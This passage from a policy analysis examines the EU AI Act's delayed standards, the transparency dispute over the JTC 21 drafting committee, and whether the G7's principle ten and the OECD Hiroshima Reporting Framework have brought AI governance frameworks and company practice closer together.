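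The EU then postponed the legal deadlines through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The duties for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), less than seven weeks before the first of the old deadlines.

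Without the postponement, companies would have had to interpret broad requirements alone and might have guessed wrong, a problem especially for small firms without a legal department. But the Act lets companies comply without standards, which only make compliance easier. The draft of EN 18286 notes that legislators write such requirements so that companies can show conformity without harmonised standards. The postponement also makes job applicants wait 16 months longer for the protection.

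Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudswoman that it was not planning any for the time being and might issue guidance instead. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

JTC 21 is not slow for Europe, where harmonised standards take six years on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed rule changes to cut this to four years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. It would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other SDOs contribute, which could bring in more international work.

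### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. In July the group complained to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who was writing rules with legal effect.

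Its legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group concluded that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests, as it does for its own expert groups.

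In its reply, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments do not apply to drafts or minutes. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems, along with much of the expertise. The Commission had already told the campaigners in a written answer (European Commission, 2025) that anyone could apply to take part through a national body and read the documents that way.

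The need for expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, but the complaint was largely about disclosing which ones do. An expert from a large AI developer could contribute just as much if her employer were publicly listed. Having to join a committee is also a heavy requirement for someone who only wants to read its minutes.

The Commission responded to concerns about industry dominance by citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. Outsiders can't easily check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Some of the independent experts may also be consultants with industry clients, and the campaigners wanted such ties disclosed. Even an accurate headcount would not show who wrote most of the text.

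The Commission had better evidence on participation. It pays four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions to take part in European standards work of all kinds. The average annual grants range from €366,000 for the trade union organisation to €1.65 million for the small business one. Small Business Standards, one of the four, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ISO, IEC and ITU promised no comparable funding in their Seoul Statement. The Commission concedes that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles.

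Anjinho accepted much of the reply but kept asking about transparency. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had ruled only on finished standards. It was still an open question whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants, though the Commission had treated it as settled.

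The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 largely favoured the Commission. According to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards' substance meaningfully and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding, so any change depends on the Commission and on two private organisations whose rules keep working documents confidential.

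### A different route for general-purpose models

Principle ten applies to organisations that develop advanced AI systems, but the EU's harmonised standards cover high-risk uses. Hiring software, for example, could run on a simple statistical formula and still be high-risk. A developer of a leading language model may have no high-risk product, so the AI Act regulates such developers mainly through separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks.

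For these duties, developers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Like the G7's Code of Conduct, it is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with binding law. Following it does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says only harmonised standards provide.

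The Act provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and providers can use the code to show compliance until one exists. But none of the ten subjects in the 2025 request concerns these models, and the Commission says in its FAQ that the standards now in development are for high-risk systems. The code was also much quicker to produce.

The standards can still affect model developers indirectly. If the hiring software runs on another company's language model, EN 18286 requires the software's maker to manage that supplier, and the maker may ask for test results or notice of changes. A developer that sells its own hiring software would have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. Otherwise, few of the standards that an AI developer's experts help write at JTC 21 would apply to its own models.

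## Has the principle brought G7 rules and company practice closer together?

The EU's decision to write its own standards is consistent with what the G7 agreed, because the G7 never planned to give its members identical AI rules. In April 2023, six months before principle ten, its digital ministers stressed the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks that may differ between members, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office. Interoperability here means that the EU can have a binding AI Act and Japan voluntary guidelines, but a developer that has tested a model for one should be able to reuse that work for the other.

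### From standards to a questionnaire

The ministers also adopted an action plan, in which the G7 treats standards as one way to achieve interoperability. If regulators in Tokyo and Brussels accept results from the same test method, a developer can run the test once, even if they require different scores. The ministers promised to make stakeholders more aware of work on international AI standards, help them learn how to take part, and encourage adoption. They also planned a workshop on risk management frameworks, audits and possible certification schemes. G7 leaders took up the plan at their summit on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*. In principle ten, the G7 then asked companies to develop and adopt standards but did not mention interoperability between countries' rules.

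Under Italy's presidency in 2024, G7 ministers again accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" and encouraged one another to strengthen interoperability. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they also called on the OECD, following the Trento Declaration of March 2024, to develop a way to monitor whether companies were applying the Code of Conduct. This request led to the Reporting Framework.

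Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, and its government then published a toolkit for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. The toolkit lists action ten as one of three actions in the Code that such firms find especially hard to apply, according to a June 2026 guide from the Global Strategy Bureau of Japan's communications ministry. The toolkit advises these firms to choose vendors whose products comply with AI standards and to look for chances to join industry-led standards work. The first suggestion seems realistic, but the second is harder to follow because attending years of meetings is expensive.

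G7 ministers, in their Paris declaration of May 2026 under France's presidency, commended a revised Reporting Framework as a platform to "advance coherence across AI risk assessment, reporting and mitigation assessment approaches". They also welcomed the G7's work on digital standards, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

Support for interoperability therefore lasted through several presidencies and a change of policy in Washington. Support for common standards is harder to judge. The 2023 plan made specific promises about them, but the main practical tool the G7 has produced since then is a questionnaire. This looks more like a shift of emphasis than a loss of support, perhaps partly because a questionnaire is quicker to produce. The OECD launched it eleven months after the Trento Declaration, whereas an ISO standard can take three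 years.

### How a crosswalk works

Governments and companies can also connect frameworks with a crosswalk, a table that maps one framework's provisions to another's, without waiting for a new standard. Suppose a company that operates in the United States and Japan sells a customer-service chatbot and wants an ISO certificate. It worries that the chatbot might reveal one customer's personal details to another.

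Japan's framework is the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries published in April 2024 and last revised in March 2026. It merges three older guidelines and covers developers, providers and users of AI. A crosswalk for the requirement to assess risks could look like this:

| Framework | What the company should do about the possible leak | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Document how likely and how serious the impact is, under the "map" function | Voluntary US guide |
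| ISO/IEC 42001 | Estimate likelihood and consequences through a repeatable process and compare the result with its own risk criteria | Voluntary international standard, open to certification |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Understand AI's benefits and unintended risks for its particular business, and keep senior management informed | Voluntary Japanese guidance |

The company can meet most of this with a single record that describes the leak, its likelihood, the people it would harm, the test results, the safeguards and the manager responsible. This way, it doesn't have to run the same tests three times or keep three sets of files. The crosswalk also helps the company find gaps. A record prepared for NIST's framework might be thorough about the impact on customers but lack the written risk criteria that an ISO auditor would look for.

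But a crosswalk shows only that provisions cover the same subject. One framework may demand much more than another, and a crosswalk does not oblige a regulator to accept one document in place of another. For instance, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, despite the crosswalk in the draft of EN 18286. If the chatbot did leak personal details, a privacy regulator would apply its own law, and the company's record might be useful evidence but would not settle the case.

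The OECD similarly warns in its disclaimer for the Reporting Framework that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

### Standards in the two versions of the Reporting Framework

Version 1, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects ranging from risk identification to the benefits of AI for society. No section was devoted to standards. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, five section headings list action ten among the actions covered, but only three questions are directly about standards. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups, and relies much more on tick boxes. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps all three questions on standards.

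| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | Question 1g: does the organisation contribute to or use standards or best practices? | Question 5: boxes for "contributes", "uses", both or neither, then a list of documents |
| Risk management and governance policies | Question 4h: does it use them? | Question 25: yes or no, a list of documents and a written description |
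| Content provenance | Second half of 5b: does it use them? | Question 27: yes or no, with C2PA as an example, and a written description |

Companies' first task under principle ten is to help develop standards, but only question 1g in version 1 covered this. All three questions also paired "international technical standards" with "best practices", as principle ten does, so a company could answer yes without having consulted any ISO standard.

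The tick boxes in version 2.0 make answers easier to count but more ambiguous. The list under question 5 includes ISO/IEC standards, NIST's framework, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Of these, only the ISO/IEC standards are clearly international technical standards. A company that both contributes to and uses such documents ticks a single list, so readers cannot tell which ones it helped write and which it only follows. In version 1 the company could explain this in its answer, but now it has to use a field for tools and metrics or an optional comment at the end of the section.

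The new version handles provenance better. The OECD asks companies to describe the standards they use and any work in standard-setting groups, and invites them to say whether they have tested their mechanisms against removal or tampering. These questions are close to action ten's concrete goal of interoperable ways for users to recognise AI-generated content.

Version 2.0 also contains a modest example of interoperability. One of its questions and one of its boxes match promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary pledges, so a developer that has signed those commitments can use parts of the same report to show how it has acted on them.

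### What companies reported

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) analysed the first 20 submissions for the OECD, using the organisations' own accounts of their practices. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design. Larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials to establish provenance, but adoption elsewhere remained limited. The OECD also found that organisations were increasingly contributing to international provenance standards.

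The Japanese guide has more on the other two questions. From the version 1 reports, the Global Strategy Bureau concludes that the great majority of organisations use international standards or best practices for risk management and governance, and build them into internal rules and risk assessments. It finds that "several" help develop standards or best practices, often through industry consortia. It suggests ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, and NIST's framework as typical answers. Using standards therefore seems to be much more common than helping to develop them, which is unsurprising because developing them takes much more time.

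A second study, published in January 2026 by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, had a broader design. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) drew on 24 submissions, 110 survey responses, and interviews with designers of the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. The survey included people who had never submitted a report. Its questions were mostly open-ended, and researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation, so the survey is better suited to finding problems than to measuring how many companies use standards.

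The Bogen study found that different kinds of companies wrote about standards and governance in different ways:

- Some small developers submitted detailed reports in the style of an audit, citing many standards and frameworks to show that they were more mature than their size suggested.
- Large enterprise technology companies described AI safety teams, automated testing and alignment with a wide range of standards.
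- Telecommunications operators and IT services firms tended to fit AI into their existing risk management and emphasised compliance with national regulations.
- Developers of foundation models often relied on their own published material, such as system cards and safety frameworks, and were vague about how their policies worked in practice.

The last group matters most for principle ten because it builds the most advanced systems. It relies on in-house documents, so a reader who wants to know how a leading developer applies a particular standard may find little more than a link to a company policy. This does not show that the group ignores international standards.

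### Weighing the evidence

Most reporting companies say they use international standards, but this is weak evidence that principle ten is working, partly because their answers may not be accurate. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were high-level and difficult to verify. Organisations often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting, and rarely gave figures such as error rates. A company that says it "aligns with" ISO/IEC 42001 may have a certificate, or it may only have used a few of the standard's headings in an internal policy.

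The reports are also hard to compare, partly because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten also covered specific models, and one focused on models. Only eight wrote mainly as developers. TELUS Digital, for instance, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Calculating the overall share of companies that use standards would therefore mean counting developers of frontier models together with firms to which principle ten barely applies.

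Self-selection adds to the problem, because companies chose whether to report, and those with well-organised standards work had more to report and less reason to avoid it. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the questionnaire submitted a report. The companies that did not report may use standards just as much, but there is no way to tell from the reports.

Even accurate and representative answers would not show whether principle ten caused companies to use the standards. ISO published the first edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, and NIST released its framework nine months before principle ten. Companies that use them may have started for reasons unrelated to the G7. As the ICC notes, customers can impose requirements on suppliers through procurement, and AI systems often combine parts from companies in several countries. For example, a bank buying a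 chatbot may refuse to sign a contract without a certificate.

Regulation is probably the strongest rival explanation. Hersey (2025) points out in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the reports emphasise EU legislation as an influence on companies' AI governance. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules outside the EU as well. The Japanese telecommunications group NTT says in its contribution to the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) that it based its AI policies on international frameworks and on the rules and guidelines of the main countries where it operates. NTT joined the task force on the questionnaire and regards AI risk management as an area for collaboration, not competition. Since even such a committed participant drew on several sources, it is hard to credit any particular part of its policies to principle ten.

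The principle may still have had an effect, for example by helping a standards team get its budget approved or persuading a company to send an engineer to a committee. Finding out would require comparing companies' standards work before and after October 2023, preferably including some companies that never took part in the Hiroshima process. An easier first step would be for companies to report how their governance has changed and whether the framework was the reason, as Bogen and colleagues recommend.

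### Why common reporting may still help

The Reporting Framework could be worthwhile even without proof that principle ten caused any change. The OECD (2025) argues in its press release on the first analysis that voluntary reporting gives companies common reference points, which can spread good practices and reduce regulatory fragmentation. Business at OECD, which represents employers there, similarly argues that compatible rules reduce costs for companies that work in several jurisdictions. Both organizations have an interest in the framework's success, but the mechanism is plausible. If twenty companies answer the same question about how they test for risks, a standards committee can see where their methods already agree and which differences it still has to resolve.

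Participants also told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified internal responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues write that public reporting can help organisations converge on shared terms, definitions and evaluations. They suggest that governments and large customers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when awarding contracts, which would give companies a stronger reason to answer carefully.

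However, more comparable reports might deter some companies. Participants in the first round objected strongly to any ranking, arguing that it could penalise honesty. They have a point, since a developer that admits it has no tested watermark could score below one that writes vaguely about "content credentials". But customers and regulators need to compare companies if the reports are to influence decisions. Version 2.0 is a reasonable compromise, with structured answers, no scores, and separate guidance for model developers, application developers and deployers.

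Participation is still small but may be growing. The Global Strategy Bureau counted 25 organisations with published reports on 1 May 2026, only one more than in late November 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. When version 2.0 came out four weeks later, 57 organisations had pledged to complete it. Some companies, such as Microsoft and Fujitsu, are in both groups, and organisations that pledged have not necessarily published a report.

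The OECD's (2026) list of pledges includes the model developers Mistral AI and Cohere, but also the retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP. Many of the names are French, presumably because France held the presidency and hosted the launch. Growth of this kind will show more about how companies choose and use AI than about who writes standards for the most advanced models.

The OECD's next analysis will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD should then be able to count how many organisations claim to contribute to standards. Comparing the results with the first round will be difficult, because a company that wrote a paragraph then may now tick a box without having changed its practices.
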